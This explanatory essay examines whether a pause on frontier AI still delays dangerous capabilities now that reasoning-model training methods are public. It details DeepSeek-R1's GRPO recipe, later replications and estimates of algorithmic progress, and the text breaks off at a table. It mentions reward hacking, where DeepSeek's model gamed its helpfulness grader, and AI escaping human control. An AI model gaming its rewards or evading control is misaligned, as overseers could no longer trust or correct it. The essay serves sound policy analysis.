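# Whether pausing frontier AI development still works once training methods are public

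## What a pause would stop and which ingredients are public

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. A pause would stop companies from building models more capable than the best ones in existence, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. People could still use today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they do now (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Pacing, a milder proposal, would deliberately slow frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports pacing but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes this view and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

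Pausing the leading companies makes most sense if they have something others lack. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method for turning a language model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Many developers have since reproduced the result. Some conclude that a pause by the leaders would no longer hold back dangerous capabilities. Others reply that computing power, strong starting models and having a leader to follow still matter, so a pause can delay those capabilities.

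### From the 2023 letter to reasoning models

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, 2023, that had 27,565 signatures by early May. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter did not explain how to measure a system's power or say whether cheaply improving an existing model would break the pause. The signatories were worried about a race to "ever-larger" models, so leaving out cheap improvements hardly mattered to the danger they had in mind.

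Later that year, researchers, forecasters and activists debated a pause in more detail. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, they roughly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, for example those that took more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) than GPT-4. They would also monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries outside the ban. The participants disagreed on almost everything else, including whether any of this could work.

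Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that a temporary ban on large training runs might not affect the improvements developers make after the main run, better algorithms or the stock of hardware. Developers could then find new ways of scaling up that the ban did not cover, and progress might end up much faster than if nobody had paused. He thought a US moratorium above a compute threshold would probably be good even with those gaps, largely because of the signal it would send abroad, though he said he had very low confidence in this.

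Nathan Labenz returned to the matter in an interview in Cognitive Revolution's *Historic AI Developments & the Emerging Shape of Superintelligence*, after the first open reasoning models appeared. He said "governance gets a lot harder" if developers can spread training across distant sites and if the further training that shapes a model's behavior has become "quite cheap". The interview is undated, but Labenz mentions trying Grok 3 in the previous days or weeks, which puts it in early 2025.

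### What goes into a frontier model

Developers start with a base model, which learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion of them. It is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek released the file and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret. So anyone can download a base model, though not one of the best, and making a new one remains expensive. Labenz thought people had overstated how cheap DeepSeek's was. The widely repeated figure of $6 million covers the computing for a single training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and fixed investment.

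The next step is further training through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the recipe is public. The model attempts a task, an automatic check tests whether the result is correct, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because answers are easy to check. Labenz noted that several variants seem to work and that none needs an especially complicated setup, but he left open how well they carry over to tasks without a clear right answer. If the check is poor, the model learns to satisfy it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A group needs some resources for such training, but not vast ones. Labenz first said that "really anyone" could do it, then took that back as a little too permissive.

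Developers can buy or rent chips, within the limits of export controls, but frontier models require far more of them than other models do. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that favors a global pause concede that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on one computer. But they argue that a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra. The supply chain for those chips is narrow. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

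Distributed training, the first of Labenz's two conditions, affects how easily a government could find such a project. At each training step, the chips calculate a correction for every parameter. In the simplest procedure, all the sites must exchange and merge these corrections before the next step. For DeepSeek's model, that means 671 billion corrections, or hundreds of gigabytes, per step. Companies therefore put their chips in one place with very fast connections. Researchers at Google and elsewhere have found ways to reduce and stagger this traffic. Labenz inferred that a well-organized group could in theory use scattered sites to train a base model near the frontier of early 2025, though probably not at the scale the leading Western companies were heading for. The group would then need more chips to run the model.

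Much of the text for a base model is on the open internet. Outside suppliers sell practice tasks, which developers call environments, with automatic checks included. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories can train on the same environments and specialized datasets as American ones for less money. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anyone who can query the stronger model in sufficient volume can do this, but only as long as stronger models keep appearing.

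Engineering know-how is supposed to be secret, but it leaks constantly. ChinaTalk's list of leaks includes espionage, researchers' blog posts, and conversations at San Francisco house parties. Developers who are behind also benefit from just knowing which efficiency gains have worked for others. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, regards this as a serious obstacle to any pause, because research on algorithms is much harder for governments to monitor than access to chips. As algorithms improve, the same chips outside the pause yield more capability, at least if their owner can get the best algorithms.

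### Who pauses, and for what purpose

A single company can pause in more than one way. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead", in which the front-runner slows down only as far as its lead allows, from "dropping out of the race", in which it accepts falling behind. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a more conditional pause, in which the company would stop its frontier training runs and perhaps its small-scale capability research, move those staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody else followed. Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but objects to a strategy of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz (2026) also rejects Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but grants that the practical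 differences are smaller than they look.

One country could impose a pause on all its companies at once. The simplest version in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Even then, companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers would keep finding efficiencies. The group still expects a purely American pause to also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal.

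A coalition of countries could also refuse to sell chips to outsiders. A pause by all states would go furthest, and there are at least two designs for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that includes limits on training compute. The researchers who wrote for Mint would instead halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow chips that can only run existing ones. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, suggests a duration of perhaps ten years in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

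Whether a country joins a pause depends partly on who has already joined. Carlsmith illustrates this with two rival countries and invented numbers. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if you build superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither of you rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh whatever you gain by winning. Each side then has reason to do what the other does, so a pause by one country could in principle lead the other to pause. Carlsmith also says this fails if one government does not believe in the risk.

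People want a pause for two purposes. One is to keep dangerous tools, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, away from malicious users. The other is to prevent the creation of AI that escapes human control. Scher and colleagues name both, while Carlsmith writes mainly about the second. A model that anyone can download may defeat the first purpose and leave the second intact. danielms (2026) argues for this split in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. On this view, the main danger comes from AI systems that improve their own successors. Current open-weight models are too weak to do that, and the laboratories that trail the frontier lack the necessary computing power. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument offers no reassurance about biological weapons.

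### Measuring a pause by the delay it causes

Here, a pause is effective to the extent that it delays the date at which someone reaches a given capability. The length of the halt is a poor guide to that delay. Lifland, whose organization models AI progress, estimates that holding back one pretraining run (the training of a base model) by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Both figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low, but the gap between six weeks and three days is large enough that the point still holds.

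The delay needs measuring twice, once for the most advanced developer anywhere and once for a small malicious group.

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of the second and stops for a year. If the second continues at its old speed, it reaches the capability six months after the leader would have, so the year-long pause delays the capability by only six months. This is the limit Carlsmith means when he says that a company burning its lead has only as much time as the lead provides. But if the second developer was moving quickly because it could learn from the leader, it now slows down, and the delay is longer than six months.

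A small malicious group waits for someone to release a good enough base model instead of training its own, then adds whatever further training it can afford. A pause cannot delay what the group could already do with a model it has downloaded. Karnofsky made a similar point about theft in 2023, arguing that once a model's weights are widely available, later improvements in training might make that same model more dangerous. A pause can delay only the capabilities that need a stronger base model than those already released, and only if it also delays the next release.

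### The argument under test

The case against a pause by the leading developers has four steps.

1. The method for training reasoning models is public.
2. The other ingredients are within reach of people who would not join a pause.
3. Together, the method and the other ingredients suffice for dangerous capabilities.
4. So a pause by the leaders does not stop the danger.

The nine cases that follow test these steps, starting with DeepSeek's publication. The meaning of the second step depends on who pauses. If one company stops, those outside the pause include rival frontier companies that already have every ingredient, so publishing a method makes little difference to them. If all states stop, those outside are covert projects and small groups. Governments can seize chips but can't withdraw a published paper, so a public method helps these groups a great deal.

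The third step may be true of one capability and false of another, so cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion need separate treatment. The fourth step does not follow from the other three if a pause is judged by how much delay it causes. Outsiders might have everything they need to reach a dangerous capability and still take two years longer than the leaders would have taken. The first three steps would then all be true, but the pause would have delayed that capability by two years.

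## DeepSeek-R1: the reasoning method is published

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. o1 writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives results for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem exam for the strongest US high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each.

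OpenAI explained very little about how it had done this. It credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and published a chart showing that accuracy rises with more training and more time spent on each answer, but it did not disclose the algorithm, data or model size. It also showed users only a summary of o1's chains of thought. This was partly for safety, since OpenAI wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and did not want to show such reasoning to users. It also cited "competitive advantage", and hiding the reasoning kept competitors from training on it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning they could not read.

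The method stayed secret for about four months. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how to train a reasoning model, and released the weights of its models. In the paper's first version, the company claimed performance comparable to o1's on reasoning tasks. Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds the costs, the failed attempts and much of the detail about data.

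### How the training works

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind its December 2024 release. The team skipped initial training on reasoning examples written by people because it suspected that these would limit what the model could discover.

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. DeepSeek used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to reason first and then give its final answer in a marked place, where a program could find it. The program compared mathematics answers with the known ones and ran code against test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek also rewarded answers that kept to the required format, but it did not grade the reasoning itself.

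The next calculation compares each answer with the others the model gave to the same question. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives every answer a score A:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer then scores 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer were right, it would score about +2.65, because a right answer scores higher when right answers are rarer. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal, so the method needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

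Finally, the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. To keep this stable, it limits how far a single round can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The program maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

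The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer much more likely all at once brings no extra benefit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

GRPO mainly saves computing. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older algorithm did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO is probably not the only algorithm that would have worked.

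R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME problems, its accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. DeepSeek added no worked examples between these measurements, so the gain came from reinforcement learning and not from imitating better solutions. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had trained the model to use them.

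The model may have seen some of the problems during training. DeepSeek removed millions of texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledged that reworded versions could remain in the web pages it used as training data. As a check, the team tested the finished R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model was trained. R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent, so memorization can't explain most of the result.

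### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had its V3 model and human annotators rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model on them.
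2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write many answers and kept the correct ones. It trained on about 600,000 of these, plus about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Since no program can check helpfulness, separate models trained on ranked answers supplied that reward.

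DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. When it used them for more steps, the model learned to score higher with the grader but got worse at programming. Such reward hacking makes it hard to extend the method beyond subjects with clear right answers, which DeepSeek called an open challenge.

The scores at each point show what the extra stages bought.

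| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Graduate-level science questions, GPQA Diamond (%) | Competitive programming rating, Codeforces | Win rate in open-ended answers, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 87.6 |

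In mathematics and science, R1's four training stages added almost nothing to what R1-Zero's single, simple run had achieved, and the science score fell. Someone who wants a capable model and does not care how polished its answers are could stop at R1-Zero. But R1's programming rating is nearly 600 points higher than R1-Zero's, so a group that wants help with software has reason to use the longer procedure.

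DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller open-weight models made by other companies, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. This process, called distillation, involved no reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, the smallest model solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek described this as beating the best closed models, which is true for mathematics but not in general. The same model did far worse than GPT-4o on science questions and on one of two programming tests, though it did better on the other. The 32-billion-parameter version did well on all the tests and solved 72.6 percent of the AIME problems.

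DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well without training on R1's outputs. It ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model and got 47.0 percent, far below the 72.6 percent from training on those outputs. So for anyone with limited computing power, the easiest way to get a good reasoning model is to train on the visible reasoning of a better one. OpenAI had withheld its model's reasoning, but DeepSeek released R1's along with the method.

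### What the run cost and what DeepSeek kept back

In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $294,000. According to the supplement, training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at a rental rate of $2 an hour.

The sum excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The published method therefore accounts for roughly 5 percent of the combined bill. The sum also excludes salaries, trial runs on other chips with a 30-billion-parameter model, and approaches that failed. DeepSeek had tried grading each step of the reasoning and the kind of tree search used in game-playing programs, but neither worked at scale. It described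 these failures, so its imitators did not have to pay to repeat them.

DeepSeek released the weights, the code for running the finished models, instructions and a sample of the data, but not the full training data or the code for the reinforcement learning. Anyone copying the method therefore has to write their own training program and collect their own questions.

The supplement makes the second job easier than it sounds, because it describes the collection in detail: 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition questions, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It also explains how to build automatic checks where none exist. For an early set of examples, DeepSeek took 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites that do not publish their test cases. It had one of its older models write new tests, then kept only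 those that accepted known correct solutions and caught known wrong ones. Collecting this material takes work but no special access, because most of it is on the open internet.

### Who has reproduced it

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 at the same time as R1 and reported a score of 77.5 percent on the 2024 AIME. Like R1, it was trained using reinforcement learning without tree search or step-by-step grading. Moonshot could hardly have copied the method from a paper released alongside its own, so it seems to have developed it independently. DeepSeek says it ran its first successful small experiment before OpenAI announced o1. Several groups were evidently close to the method in 2024, and it would probably have become public even if DeepSeek had not published it.

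Academic groups soon repeated the basic effect at very small scale. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, and the group put the cost at less than $30. The result confirms that the mechanism works, but it provides little evidence about dangerous abilities, because a program can check a Countdown answer instantly and the game requires almost no knowledge.

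DeepSeek's trials show that the method's success depends heavily on the starting model. Early on, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method began to work with models of 32 billion parameters and more. Yet a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME after similar training, while the ordinary chat version of that model scored 7.9 percent. Size is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model can benefit, because what the model has already learned about the subject also matters.

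After R1 appeared, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, the published method might not be enough without a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples, but conceded that the base model's training data included AI-written text already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that replication attempts suggested the method was good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

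*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), published by Microsoft AI in June 2026, provides better evidence. It describes a reasoning model that the company built from scratch, without copying any other developer's model. Microsoft did not deliberately include machine-written text in the base model's training data and tried to remove any that had come in from the web. The reinforcement learning started from a version with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". Microsoft used GRPO with the same score formula and prompt as DeepSeek. The finished model solved 97.0 percent of the 2025 AIME problems. These are Microsoft's own figures, and no filter for machine-written text is perfect, but the results make it unlikely that the method depends on having a better model to imitate.

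Microsoft, however, had far more resources than a university group. The base model has about a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for any one piece of text, and Microsoft trained it on 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* reports that the later training used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and more than 160,000 programming questions, compared with about 90,000 checkable problems in DeepSeek's.

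The published recipe was also fragile over long runs. Microsoft AI reports that updates were sometimes large enough to ruin the model, and that tiny numerical differences between the program that generates answers and the program that learns from them could build up until training collapsed. Its engineers limited extreme updates and added a control that keeps the model's answers varied. When a run did collapse, they trained a fresh copy on about a million good answers from before the collapse and continued from there. Outsiders in January 2025 would have had to find these fixes themselves, but the fixes have been public since June 2026.

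### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

How far outsiders can get with this method depends on what it does to a base model. It may teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University, examines this using pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. An example with invented numbers shows why the measure is useful. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 percent. Now suppose that training produces a model that always solves four-fifths of the problems and never solves the rest. Training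 has raised pass@1 to 80 percent but lowered pass@256 from about 99 percent to 80 percent.

The Tsinghua group found this crossover across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and the group concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new reasoning patterns.

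Several of DeepSeek's findings fit this view. The scoring formula provides no training signal until at least one answer in the group is right, which may be why weak models did not improve. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of the success to the base model, which had been trained on so much worked mathematics and code that it could already generate plausible solutions for the later training to select from.

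The main reply is that those runs were too short. In May 2025, Nvidia researchers published *ProRL*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model beat the starting model even with many attempts, and solved some problems that the starting model never solved. But the starting model was one of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so it had already learned a stronger model's reasoning patterns. The result therefore does not show that a raw base model would have gained as much.

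The title of a 2026 paper answers the Tsinghua group almost word for word: *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*. A curriculum here means controlling the difficulty of tasks as training proceeds. This might help because, under the scoring formula, a model that fails a hard problem in all 16 attempts learns nothing from it. Practice on easier problems may bring the hard one within occasional reach, and the formula can then reinforce its successes. If this is right, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because short runs on a fixed set of problems would mostly make existing ability reliable, while long runs on progressively harder problems could extend it.

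Even if the training adds no new ability and only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already perform, it could make the model more useful to someone planning harm. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand tries. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time.

The dispute matters for the second step of the case against a pause, the claim that people who would not join can get everything else a developer needs. If the training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, strong base models are the scarce resource. A pause that stopped the release of better ones would then limit small groups to what existing models contain, though that could be more than anyone has yet brought out. If long training adds new abilities, a group can go further with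 a base model it already has, and the second step depends on whether it can afford enough chips and collect enough checkable tasks. If distillation is the best source of new reasoning, outsiders need to copy someone ahead of them, and a pause by the leaders would gradually close that gap.

Current evidence suggests that the base model matters a great deal under either view. DeepSeek had a strong incentive to promote its training method, yet it concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require "more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

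### Early policy readings

R1's release caused US stock prices to fall sharply, and many people took it as proof that computing power no longer mattered. R1-Zero is a very clear example of the gap that Holden Karnofsky had seen in bans on large training runs.

Dario Amodei read R1 differently, arguing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the new kind of training was at an unusually early point. All the companies were still spending very little on it, so a modest sum bought a large improvement and several of them could make good reasoning models at once. He expected this to end as the leaders raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond, and he concluded that restricting China's access to chips had become more important. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's and was arguing for restrictions on it, but his prediction does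 not depend on his motives. Microsoft's run in 2026 is at least consistent with the prediction, since it used the same formula with far more chips and questions and took a model well past R1.

R1 also raised doubts about compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. DeepSeek's base model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning then raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent for a few percent of the base model's cost. A regulator counting only operations would have seen almost no difference between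 the base model and the reasoning model.

That is a good objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to using it to decide which developers a rule covers. R1's training took little compute because DeepSeek already had a strong base model, and making one still takes a large project with many chips, which a government may be able to find. The EU's threshold was too high to cover DeepSeek's base model, but a lower one would have covered it before the reinforcement learning began. A government could also require developers to test a model again after further training, however little compute that training took.

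None of this helps with base models that are already public. A threshold could have covered DeepSeek's base model while the company was training it in 2024. Now anyone can download the model and apply the published method using less computing power than any threshold a government is likely to set.

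## How much computing power new training methods need

A compute threshold can still prevent developers from training new base models. How long it remains effective depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less compute. Researchers find these methods by running experiments, which need chips, so limits on computing power might also slow the search.

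*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the search for new training methods has taken. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, so he had reason to hope that compute limits would slow the search. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow it much.

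### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett chose two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because both were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described them in detail. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or their immediate predecessors. Some change the model's architecture, some change how developers prepare the training text, and many spread the work more efficiently across chips.

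For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The total includes the training of every model in the paper, even those trained only for comparison. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop in 2017, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

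Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so a brief test is enough to show that they work. But that test can need a lot of hardware. The work on one technique for splitting a model across machines used as much capacity as about 480 of Nvidia's later H100 chips.

Barnett then asked which of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. About half would still have been possible if every project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. About half would also have been possible with a cap of eight H100 GPUs.

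Barnett's table also shows that the computing needed for new methods rose quickly. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 each took more than 6 × 10²² operations, over 1,500 times as many as the Transformer and far more than GPT-2's training. A cap at GPT-2's level would therefore have blocked nearly all the 2024 innovations on the list, and the half of the full list that it would have allowed is mostly older work. Leaving out innovations that took almost no operations, Barnett found that the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and he sums up the trend as a yearly doubling. The computing that chips delivered per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

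If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need almost no computation, 10²⁴ operations. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then. The caps would still be only 1 to 10 percent of the computing power developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The eight-chip result is weaker than the GPT-2 result because the table has no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, including all eight from 2024. A cap on chips also doesn't limit how long they run. Eight H100s working at 40 percent of their top speed would do about 10²³ operations in a year, at least as many as each of 29 of the 36 innovations used. Some of those 29 would still have been impossible with eight chips, because they need many chips at once.

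Barnett's figures could be too low, because he counted only published successes and left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. They could also be too high, since the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economize. Under a cap, they would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

The study also leaves out the closed companies' secret methods and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produced R1. DeepSeek used 512 chips to train R1-Zero. Eight chips of the same type would have needed about 17 months, and the method had not worked on smaller models, so an eight-chip cap might have delayed it considerably in 2024.

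### Why estimates of progress run from 3 to 60 times a year

The combined effect of past innovations is a separate question from how much compute each one needed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low rate, a model that takes 900 units of compute to train today would take 100 in two years. At the high rate, it would take a quarter of a unit.

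The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

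The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who was also lead author on MIRI's treaty proposal, compared models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The estimates ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16. An average weighted toward the estimates he trusted more was 57, which he rounded to 60. His overall estimate, which took other research into account, was only 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

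Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, while Scher's benchmark scores also reflect later improvements such as reasoning training. Scher also measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Such estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute, which makes distillation look like a huge gain in efficiency.

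The data are also poor. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and a single unusual model can change a slope a lot. Scher's slope of 30,000 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, Scher's data suggest. Training methods did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Still, when Scher removed Grok 3 and another model that used a lot of compute, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

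Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that a method with such scattered results is unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But he agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up, and his forecast for one DeepSeek model was fairly close to Scher's. Scher expected the compute needed to match the model to fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

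The low estimate has problems too. Ho now acknowledges that his 2024 study assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress much lower or higher. He now guesses that progress across all training, including the later stages, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

### How long a threshold would last

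Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a government forbids training runs above 10²⁴. That limit is a third of what DeepSeek's base model took, and about 80 H100s could reach it in a year at 40 percent of their top speed. The capability starts out 500 times above the limit. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until it drops below the limit is

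log(500) / log(r)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the capability falls below 10²⁴ | Extra years if the limit were 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 2.1 |
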